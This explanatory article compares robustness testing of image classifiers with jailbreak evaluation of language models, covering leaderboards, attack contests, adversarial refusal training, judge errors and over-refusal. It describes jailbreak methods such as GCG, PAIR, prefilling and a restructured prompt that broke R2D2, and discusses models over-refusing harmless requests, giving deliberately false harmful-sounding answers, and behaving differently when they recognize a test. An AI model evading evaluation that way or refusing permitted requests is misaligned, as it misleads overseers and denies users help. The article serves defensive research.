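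Each model's score combines how often it refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because of the kinds of harm involved. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. Testing on them corresponds to reporting an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The index is a useful measure of how models respond to familiar misuse, but a weak measure of robustness. Its attacks come from several sources, including public evaluations such as FORTRESS. According to its developer, Scale AI, FORTRESS pairs each expert-written adversarial prompt with a harmless request. But prompts written in advance are a static attack set, however skilled their writers are. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques later.

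The composite score also does not show the worst case. A model that refuses every plainly worded request but complies with most disguised ones can still score well on average, even though anyone who knows how to disguise a request could get help from it. RobustBench, by contrast, ranks each defense by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for it.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters around the model, but runs open models on its own machines without filters. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a closed model's lead over an open one may come from its filters, so the index cannot show which model has better refusal training.

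### Fair comparisons and adaptive attacks

Leaderboards have a reason to avoid adaptive attacks, since giving every model the same test seems fairest. Scale Labs explains that people wrote 91.5% of the prompts for one of its evaluations without targeting any particular model, so that the set would not favor one design over another. But real attackers target particular models, so even if two models score equally on such a set, one may still have a weakness that an attacker would find within an hour.

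RobustBench lists a standard result and a best-known result side by side. No major leaderboard for language models does quite the same. Some use other measures, such as the cost of a jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The closest equivalent to an open challenge for language models is a contest.

Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking models, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The attacks come from such contests. The company has held 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants can adapt their attacks to a model's answers, but they do not know which model they are attacking, so they cannot use what is already known about it.

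Gray Swan reports the share of attempts that succeed, not how many requests someone eventually broke. In the November 2026 contest, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, a thousand attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success if they were independent. The per-attempt rate is a fair way to rank models that face the same crowd of attackers, but it is a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve.

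The table compares the suites on the three features. For HarmBench and JailbreakBench, it describes the original 2024 versions.

| Suite | Variety of attacks | Scoring | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on RobustBench | Four attacks, one without gradients | Worst case for each picture | Anyone can submit one, and the lowest accuracy counts |
| HarmBench | Many, but fewer on closed models | Separate rate for each attack | Researchers often bring their own, with no common record of the best |
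| JailbreakBench | Several, but fewer on closed models | Separate rate for each attack, with its cost in queries | Open to outside attacks |
| Artificial Analysis | Common techniques and prompts written in advance | Composite of refusals and harmless answers | More sophisticated attacks planned |
| Gray Swan | Whatever contestants think of | Rate per attempt | Built into the contests |

### Why public attack sets go stale

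Developers can train a model on any public set of jailbreak prompts. The model then learns to refuse those prompts, and perhaps similar ones, so the attack success rate on that set falls. But the model may be as easy as before to jailbreak with other prompts. This can happen without cheating, because published jailbreaks are an obvious source of training examples, and copies of them also end up in the web text that models learn from.

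AutoAttack goes out of date more slowly than a fixed set of adversarial images because it is a program. If designers train a network on earlier adversarial images, AutoAttack computes new ones from the new network's gradients. Designers can still build a defense that AutoAttack is poorly suited to test, as happened with MeanSparse, which is why RobustBench's makers wanted adaptive attacks from the start.

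Prompts that succeed against one model can also fail against others that never trained on them, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful prompts. A low score on an old set therefore has at least three possible explanations: the developer trained on the set, the prompts suited a different model, or the new model is more robust. In Google DeepMind's tests of prompt injection, attacks from an earlier competition almost never worked on recent Gemini models, but agents attacking Gemini 4 Argon directly still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

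Some evaluators keep their prompts private. Gray Swan does so for all its benchmarks, and Scale AI adds a private set to the public part of FORTRESS. This protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the prompts are good and the judge scores responses correctly. The protection is also incomplete for closed models, because an evaluator who tests one through its developer's service has to send the developer the prompts and rely on it not to train on them.

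New contests solve the problem by replacing the attacks, but this makes results hard to compare over time. RobustBench can compare a network from 2018 with one from 2024 because both faced the same four attacks. If a model does better in one contest than an older model did in the last, the reason may be that the contestants' attacks were weaker.

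## Training on attacks, and how refusal training compares

Among image defenses, adversarial training has held up best under re-testing. The developer attacks a network throughout its training and teaches it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Refusal training also shows a model examples of what attackers might ask, but it doesn't normally search for the requests that the current model handles worst.

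### The inner search and the outer update

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss low on a set of pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause. For $n$ training pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the developer then has to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\, L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

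where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The maximum inside the sum is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developer's.

Training alternates between attacking the pictures and updating the weights. For each batch of CIFAR-10 pictures, the program holds the weights fixed and runs seven steps of PGD from a random starting point. It then holds the altered pictures fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. The program attacks a picture again each time it is reused, because the network has changed. The attack adds seven gradient computations to each update, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

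After an update, a different change to the picture may be the worst one, so this procedure may not lower the maximum loss. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, it does if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

If training made the true maximum close to zero for a picture, no allowed change could fool the network. But the program only sees the loss that its own attack reaches. Write $A(x)$ for the picture the attack produces:

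$$L(\theta, A(x), y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \text{(what the attack missed)}$$

Training on attacks lowers the network's loss on the inputs the attack finds. It can do this by lowering the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, which makes the network robust, or by making the attack fall further short of that maximum, which doesn't.

### Why the claim held up

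Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their hardest PGD attack. Croce and Hein list the reported figure as 47.04% and got 44.04% with AutoAttack, a drop of 3 percentage points. In the same tests, the accuracy of a network by Wang and Zhang fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, well below that of Mądry's network. The most robust networks Croce and Hein tested all used variants of adversarial training.

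The main reason is probably that PGD missed few effective attacks. It ran against the current weights at every update, and it reached similar losses from different starting points, even on the trained network. Mądry and colleagues also tested the network with a longer attack than they had used in training. Accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack, 45.8% against a 20-step attack, and 46.8% against an attack with a different loss. They then released the network and invited other researchers to break it.

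### Weak and precomputed attacks

One-step attacks make adversarial training cheaper, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on them at larger limits had no robustness to PGD. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, worked out why. They compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with one trained on one-step attacks, using ImageNet photos and a limit of 16/256. The table gives the share of pictures each network got wrong:

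| One-step attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Made on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Made on a different network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Made on the network itself, after a small random change | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The apparent large gain in robustness in the first row came mostly from training making the one-step attack worse at finding harmful changes. The attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. After training, the loss curved sharply near each picture, so the gradient there was a poor guide for an attacker. An attacker who never looked at the trained network did better than one with its weights, which is one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Changing the picture slightly at random before computing the gradient worked better still. Thermometer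 encoding was also trained against an attack that was too weak.

A network can't weaken attacks prepared in advance on other networks, so Tramèr and colleagues added images from such attacks to the training data. With this training, a larger network's highest error rate across 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after one-step training and 44.4% with no defense. The network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defended models.

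White-box attacks still worked about as well as before. This fits a theorem in the paper, under which a network robust to a fixed set of attacks has limited error on a future black-box attack, as long as the new attack isn't much stronger on average than those in the set. An attacker with the weights can usually build a much stronger attack.

### Changes the training left out

Mądry and colleagues trained their network on attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set limit, and their main claim covered only those attacks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested a similar CIFAR-10 network on other kinds of change. It kept 71.0% accuracy under the kind of attack it had trained on, with a limit of 4/255. When the attacker could choose, for each picture, between that attack and one that changes a few pixels a lot, accuracy fell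 to 16.4%. When the alternative was a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%.

Training on two kinds of attack at once raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. But a network trained on both pixel changes and rotations dropped to 56.0% when the attacker combined a weaker version of each.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. In their example, each input has one feature that usually indicates the right label and many others that each indicate it weakly. An attacker who can change every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones, while an attacker who can change a single feature a lot can reverse the strong one. No classifier can get its average error across these two attackers below 50%, the error rate of always giving the same answer. The conflict is less extreme for real images,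 where training on both attacks did help.

### The argument that refusal training resembles a fixed set of attacks

For a language model, let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, and $B(x)$ all the prompts an attacker might use to make the same request. An adversarial version of refusal training would solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\hat{x}\in B(x)} L(\theta, \hat{x}, y)\right]$$

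*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes an objective of this kind and notes that searching for strong jailbreaks is expensive. Ordinary refusal training leaves out the maximum. The case for expecting this to matter has four steps:

1. Image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks became more robust to similar attacks, but not to attacks designed against the trained network.
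2. Refusal training also uses a fixed set of requests. Reinforcement learning lets the model try new answers, but it doesn't look for new requests. Adding last year's jailbreaks makes the set larger without adding a search.
3. An attacker can study the finished model and look for wording unlike anything in the set.
4. Refusal training should therefore protect much better against familiar jailbreaks than against new ones, and a low success rate for familiar ones says little about the rest.

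The first step is an observation about image classifiers and may not hold for language models. Language models generalize far better from examples, so one that has learned what a dangerous request means may recognize it in wording it has never seen. A language model can also refuse in the same way whatever the context, whereas a classifier has to give different labels to different pictures.

Some evidence supports this objection. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), defensive training reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreak templates on Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to 0.0%, even though the model had not trained on the requests inside the templates. The refusals therefore carried over to new requests, but the test did not cover new templates. MetaSecAlign's training on examples of prompt injections generalized poorly, and 96% of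 adaptive injections succeeded against it.

The point about a single behavior is weaker. Refusing is easy, but a useful model also has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is again a classification problem.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Making it start with a refusal phrase was enough to lower that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

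They then compared the two versions one token at a time, on harmful answers written in advance. At position $k$, they measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

which is zero when both models give the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as they diverge. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. If an attack gets the model past the opening, it will often continue much as the base model would. As the researchers put more tokens of a harmful answer in place, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

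Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start by giving harmful help and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalizes what would come next. An inner search would target these cases.

Models may still detect the harm at that stage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple test of a model's internal activity can tell harmful answers from harmless ones even deep into the answer, and that the signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This supports part of the generalization objection, because models seem to detect harm in places where they fail to refuse.

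Developers can make refusals persist deeper into an answer without searching for attacks during training. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often improved robustness to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and compared the result with standard preference training. Across three models, the new order suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. It also made attacks that supply the start of the answer less effective.

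### R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) added a search for attacks to refusal training. The method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), uses GCG to find them. GCG took about 20 minutes to attack one request on a 7-billion-parameter model, too long to repeat at every update. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and improves the attacks gradually. Before each update, it picks eight and runs five steps of GCG on them against the current model. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

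If $x$ is an attacked request, $t$ the opening that GCG is trying to produce and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ a fixed refusal, the model trains on two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The first loss makes the harmful opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. A third, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight high-end processors.

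GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the benchmark, compared with a similar model trained without it, so some of the robustness generalized. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues warned that training might need to include several different kinds of attack.

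Within months, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) got R2D2 to comply with every request they tested, as judged by GPT-4, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. A prompt template that had worked on other models had little effect. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix, so they tried a prompt with a different structure. This prompt alone succeeded 90% of the time, and adding a random search raised the rate to 100%.

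R2D2's inner search covered only one kind of jailbreak, much as the image network's search covered only one kind of pixel change. Rotating a picture falls outside the limit set in the image network's claim, so it doesn't refute that claim. Jailbreaks, however, have no such agreed limit, and a user can send a prompt of any structure, so this result does count against R2D2 as a general defense.

### Searching in numbers instead of words

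The inner search for attacks takes up nearly all the computation in this kind of training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) ran a version of R2D2 on three models, and updating the weights took less than 3% of the total computation.

Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, made the search more efficient by running PGD on the model's embeddings and limiting how far each one could move. Ten steps were enough, and training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

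The robustness carried over to attacks made of ordinary text. On 40 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against a comparable model trained with the new method. Phi-3-Mini, trained with a variant of the method, resisted all three main attacks on every request. Training Gemma with that variant but without the attacks didn't improve its robustness, so the gains in robustness depended on the search for attacks. PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B trained with the basic method.

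Latent adversarial training also attacks the activity in the model's inner layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) started from Llama-3-8B, which already refuses many requests, and compared further refusal training with and without an inner search of embeddings and inner layers:

| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | The same with an inner search |
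|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

For most attacks, refusal training without a search brought most of the improvement, a better result than one would expect from the comparison with image classifiers. But PAIR, which rewrites its requests in response to the model's answers, succeeded at least as often after plain refusal training as before. Adding the inner search reduced its success rate to 3.3%. Small differences in the table may not mean much, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes the automatic judge counted were false. They also found jailbreaks for the most robust version by hand, though with some difficulty.

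### Models from the large developers

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack and can produce new attacks as its targets improve. This is closer to the min-max formula than training on a fixed collection of attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, so some of the robustness generalized. But those attacks also came from GPT-Red, so this was a milder test than the one R2D2 failed.

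*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of three Anthropic models, found a similar divide between old and new attacks. It covers 7,826 harmful requests and counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agree. Attacks that only disguise a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's answers. For the two kinds of attack used on all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

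These are low rates for attacks that were new to the models, and they support the generalization objection. But robustness got worse from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The study also can't separate the effects of Anthropic's training methods from those of the models' general ability.

### Over-refusal

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after normal training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every picture the same label. A language model can fail in the same way by refusing every request. R2D2 includes a loss on ordinary conversations to prevent this.

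This training only partly worked. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked more politely. It treated harmful requests the same way, refusing blunt ones and answering polite ones. The harmful examples in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing as well as the harmful content. This made it both less useful and less safe. Xhonneux and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models, though R2D2 refused harmless requests far more often.

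The problem had hardly shown up on standard ability tests. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.5 for a similar model, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the method preserved general performance. But MT-Bench questions differ in style from the commands R2D2 had learned to refuse. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU usually don't use the chat format, so a model can score well on them and still refuse many users' requests.

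Over-refusal is harder to measure than an image classifier's lost accuracy. Any set of ordinary photos can test a classifier, but testing a language model requires harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones it trained on. The latent adversarial training study had GPT-4 write such requests, and its most robust Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of them, though its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the strength of the training attack on Gemma and got models ranging from robust but useless to slightly more capable than the original but easier to attack. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that refusal training without an inner search for attacks also makes models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming.

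## Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded

Deciding whether a language model's response gives harmful help takes judgment, unlike checking whether an image classifier's label is wrong. The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate enormously. Evaluators usually collect too many responses to read themselves, so most use another model as the judge.

### How judges work and how they err

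The crudest way to judge an attack is to search the response for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and count the attack as a success if none appear. This overstates how often attacks succeed, because a response without these phrases may only repeat the question or be gibberish. It can also make a defense look stronger than it is, because a model may apologize and then answer anyway.

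Better judges assess the content of a response. Some are classifiers trained on human-labeled responses, like the one that comes with HarmBench. Others are general language models instructed to score each response, and the evaluator counts any response that scores above some threshold as harmful. Some benchmarks also have experts write four to seven questions about each request, so that the judge checks for specific content.

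Even judges that make no mistakes can disagree, because they apply different standards:

| Response to a dangerous request | Did it avoid refusal phrases? | Did the model comply? | Is the answer useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No | No | No |
| Agrees to help, then rambles | Yes | No | No |
| Gives full instructions that don't work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apologizes, then gives instructions that work | No | Yes | Yes |

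A test of refusal training should count an attack as successful if the model complies, even if the chemistry in its answer is wrong, because the model has still failed to refuse. To measure how dangerous the model is, testers should instead judge whether the answer is useful.

Judges that miss real harm make defenses look better than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If a defense makes a model apologize more often, some of its apparent robustness may come from the judge's reaction to the apology.

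### A Coin Flip for Safety

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its decisions with people's on a fixed set of responses, and they report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, examined whether that agreement holds when the responses come from attacks.

The researchers drew 100 requests from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models ranging from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were plain requests, GCG, Geisler and colleagues' judge-guided version of GCG, PAIR, and best-of-N, which tried up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request. A judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark scored every response from 0 to 1. People then read only the responses that scored above 0.5 and rated them from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

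This produced 6,642 human labels. The researchers wrote 2,370 of them, and labelers they hired wrote the rest after passing a quiz. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions.

Of the 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78%, but this must be a slip, because it also says that fewer responses received each higher rating.) A difference in standards doesn't explain this. The judge should have flagged fewer responses than the labelers did, because it is supposed to look for useful information, while they counted even a willing but incorrect answer as harmful.

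The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the score above which a judge calls a response harmful would not have helped much. The researchers measured how often another judge, JailJudge, gave a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, this figure ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, and guessing would give 50%.

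### Why a judge can agree with people and still be wrong about most successes

Souly and colleagues had reported that the StrongREJECT judge agreed with people better than any earlier one. Both results can be true, because harmful responses are rare when an attack makes thousands of attempts. Let $h$ be the share of responses that are harmful, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, is

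$$\frac{ht}{ht + (1-h)f}$$

Suppose an attack collects 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others will flag 90 harmful responses and 297 harmless ones. It agrees with people on 97% of all responses, but only 23% of the successes it reports are real.

The judge's false positives inflate best-of-N's success rate the most, because the attack stops at the first response the judge flags. If a judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless responses, it will flag about ten of 10,000 refusals, so the evaluator will almost certainly count the attack as a success even if the model always refuses. On the smallest model in the study, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

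This correction is rough. It can only lower a success rate, so it doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed. It also lowers the rate too much for requests with several flagged responses, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

The study's title somewhat overstates the problem. The judges being tested saw only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. If half the responses in such a set are harmful, a judge that always agreed with the StrongREJECT judge would flag everything and score 50%. Accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that judges make the same mistakes as the StrongREJECT judge, not that they guess. The study also provides little evidence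 about missed harm, because nobody read the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had not flagged.

People rated only flagged responses, and the same selection affects another of its findings. As the attacks ran longer, people did not rate the responses as more harmful, and the researchers suggest that the attacks may be exploiting flaws in the judges. But if an attack gets twice as many responses flagged and the same share of them are harmful, it has produced twice as many harmful responses. The finding still makes the gains that Geisler and colleagues reported from guiding GCG with a judge less certain, especially since JailJudge did worst, at 48%, on responses from that attack.

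Adding judges helps less than one might hope. If $p$ is the share of judges that call a response harmful, the study measures their agreement as

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The agreement score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one vote scores only 0.19. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. Requiring four out of five judges to agree, as the outside study of Anthropic's models did, removes mistakes that one judge makes alone but not those that most judges share.

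The researchers also picked out the 41 requests that judges handled best. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 53% or 57% on all 100 requests (the paper gives both figures). Some improvement was guaranteed, because the researchers chose the requests by the judges' accuracy. A benchmark restricted to such requests would also leave out harms that are hard to recognize, such as subtle propaganda.

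### When a defense's filter resembles the judge

Many defenses include a filter that blocks the model's response if it looks harmful. A judge also checks whether the response is harmful, to decide whether the attack succeeded. If the filter and the judge are the same model with the same threshold, the measured attack success rate will be 0%, because the filter has already blocked every response the judge would flag. Any harmful responses the filter misses still reach the user, but the judge misses them too.

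The effect is smaller if the judge only partly resembles the filter. Suppose that 100 attacks each get a model to write something harmful, and that the filter blocks 80 of the responses. The true success rate is 20%. A judge that also misses one harmful response in five, but whose mistakes are independent of the filter's, will find 16 of the remaining 20. If the judge tends to miss the same responses as the filter, it will find fewer, and the evaluator will credit the difference to the defense.

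Judges from different developers can also share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, each judge's two rates would be about the same. The rates don't separate false alarms from missed harm, though, and only shared misses would make a filter look better than it is.

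Training can create the same circularity without a filter. If a developer uses a judge's safety scores to reward a model during training, then tests the model with the same judge, the results may measure how well the model learned what that judge scores as safe.

People have to check some responses to detect this problem. They can catch false alarms by reading the reported successes, as Nasr and colleagues did for their adaptive attacks, but they also have to read responses that the judge marked harmless to catch missed harm. Schwinn and Geisler did both in their tests of circuit breakers and found mistakes of each kind.

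### Jailbroken answers that are useless or false

A jailbreak can get a model to comply but give a bad answer. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make a model less capable. They argue that this is why earlier judges rated attacks as more successful than human raters did, since those judges gave credit for responses that contained little of use. The StrongREJECT benchmark therefore uses requests for specific harmful information and scores how much of it each response provides.

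But a judge may not know whether a recipe for a dangerous chemical would work, and evaluators can't safely try it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this problem with questions that have known answers. In one experiment, the researchers used instructions to make Llama 3.1 70B refuse two kinds of question, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They then jailbroke the model and checked its answers. Write $U_{\text{base}}$ for the share of questions that the model gets right before anyone makes it refuse, and $U_{\text{jail}}$ for the share it gets right when a jailbreak has succeeded. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of this accuracy that is lost:

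$$\text{JTax} = \frac{U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{jail}}}{U_{\text{base}}}$$

If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the tax is one third. If that attack succeeds on 95% of questions, it yields correct answers to 57% of them. An attack that succeeds on 70% of questions with no tax yields correct answers to 63%, so it is more useful to the attacker despite its lower success rate.

The definition counts only successful jailbreaks, so failing often doesn't raise an attack's tax. The method's main weakness is that a model instructed to refuse arithmetic may behave differently from one extensively trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the tax on real jailbreaks could be higher or lower than measured.

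A model may also deliberately give a false answer that sounds harmful, which the judge then counts as a successful jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* summarizes work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who call this strategic dishonesty. That paper also describes other research in which judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge, which would explain why such answers fool them.

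Deliberately false answers make attacks look more successful than they are, but they are hardly a reliable defense. An attacker may notice that the answer is wrong and ask again, and an evaluator who can't tell false answers from true ones doesn't know how often the model gives each.

### What a low rate per attempt means

Gray Swan tests how well models resist jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it reports that the chance of a break within one attempt was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones.

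If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at 1.4% would be

$$1 - 0.986^{100} \approx 76\%$$

The same calculation for some of Gray Swan's other results gives:

| Model and type of weapon | 1 attempt (measured) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
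| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

Real requests are not equally difficult, and this lowers the average. Once an attacker has broken a request, breaking it again adds to the success rate per attempt but not to the number of requests broken. Here are three ways in which the average could come to 1.4%, with invented numbers:

| Chance per attempt | Share of requests broken within 100 attempts |
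|---|---|
| 1.4% for every request | 76% |
| 0.1% for half the requests, 2.7% for the other half | 52% |
| 14% for one request in ten, 0% for the rest | 10% |

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt. This function is concave in $p$, rising steeply at first and then leveling off. By Jensen's inequality, its average over requests of different difficulty can't exceed its value at the average $p$. If the average $p$ is 1.4%, the average chance of at least one success is therefore at most 76%.

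An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit, because the attempts are no longer independent. If the chance of success per attempt starts at 1.4% and doubles to 2.8% after 20 failures, the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts rises to 92%. Jain and colleagues found such an effect when they compared attackers who could see their earlier attempts with attackers who couldn't.

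Longer conversations also give an attacker a chance to adapt. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a security vendor's report on 15 models, compares attacks that use a single message with attacks spread over several. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. These increases don't prove that the attacker adapted, since ten independent attempts with a 2.74% chance each would also produce at least one success about 24% of the time. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations, which extra attempts alone can't explain. The two tests seem to measure partly different weaknesses, so an evaluator can't calculate one result from the other.

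Attackers also differ in skill. In one tally of Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. Even so, few contestants probably had a success rate close to the average, and the best can do better than that.

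Judge errors matter more when the attack success rate is low. Suppose a judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An attack that succeeds 0.4% of the time would then appear to succeed 1.4% of the time. If attempts are independent and requests are equally difficult, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts about 33% of the time, but the judge's rate would imply about 76%.

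### Models that recognize a test

An image classifier labels a picture the same way whether a researcher or an attacker sends it, but a language model can infer from a prompt that it is probably being tested and may then behave differently. Even a perfect judge can't correct for this, because it scores only the responses the model gave during the test.

Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of the attacks in a test as tests. It gives harmful help at rate $a$ when it recognizes a test and at rate $b$ when it doesn't. The evaluator measures

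$$ra + (1-r)b$$

With invented values of 80% for $r$, 0.5% for $a$ and 5% for $b$, the measured rate is 1.4%, but attackers whose prompts don't resemble a test would succeed 5% of the time. Nobody has published such a breakdown for GPT-6.2 Astra.

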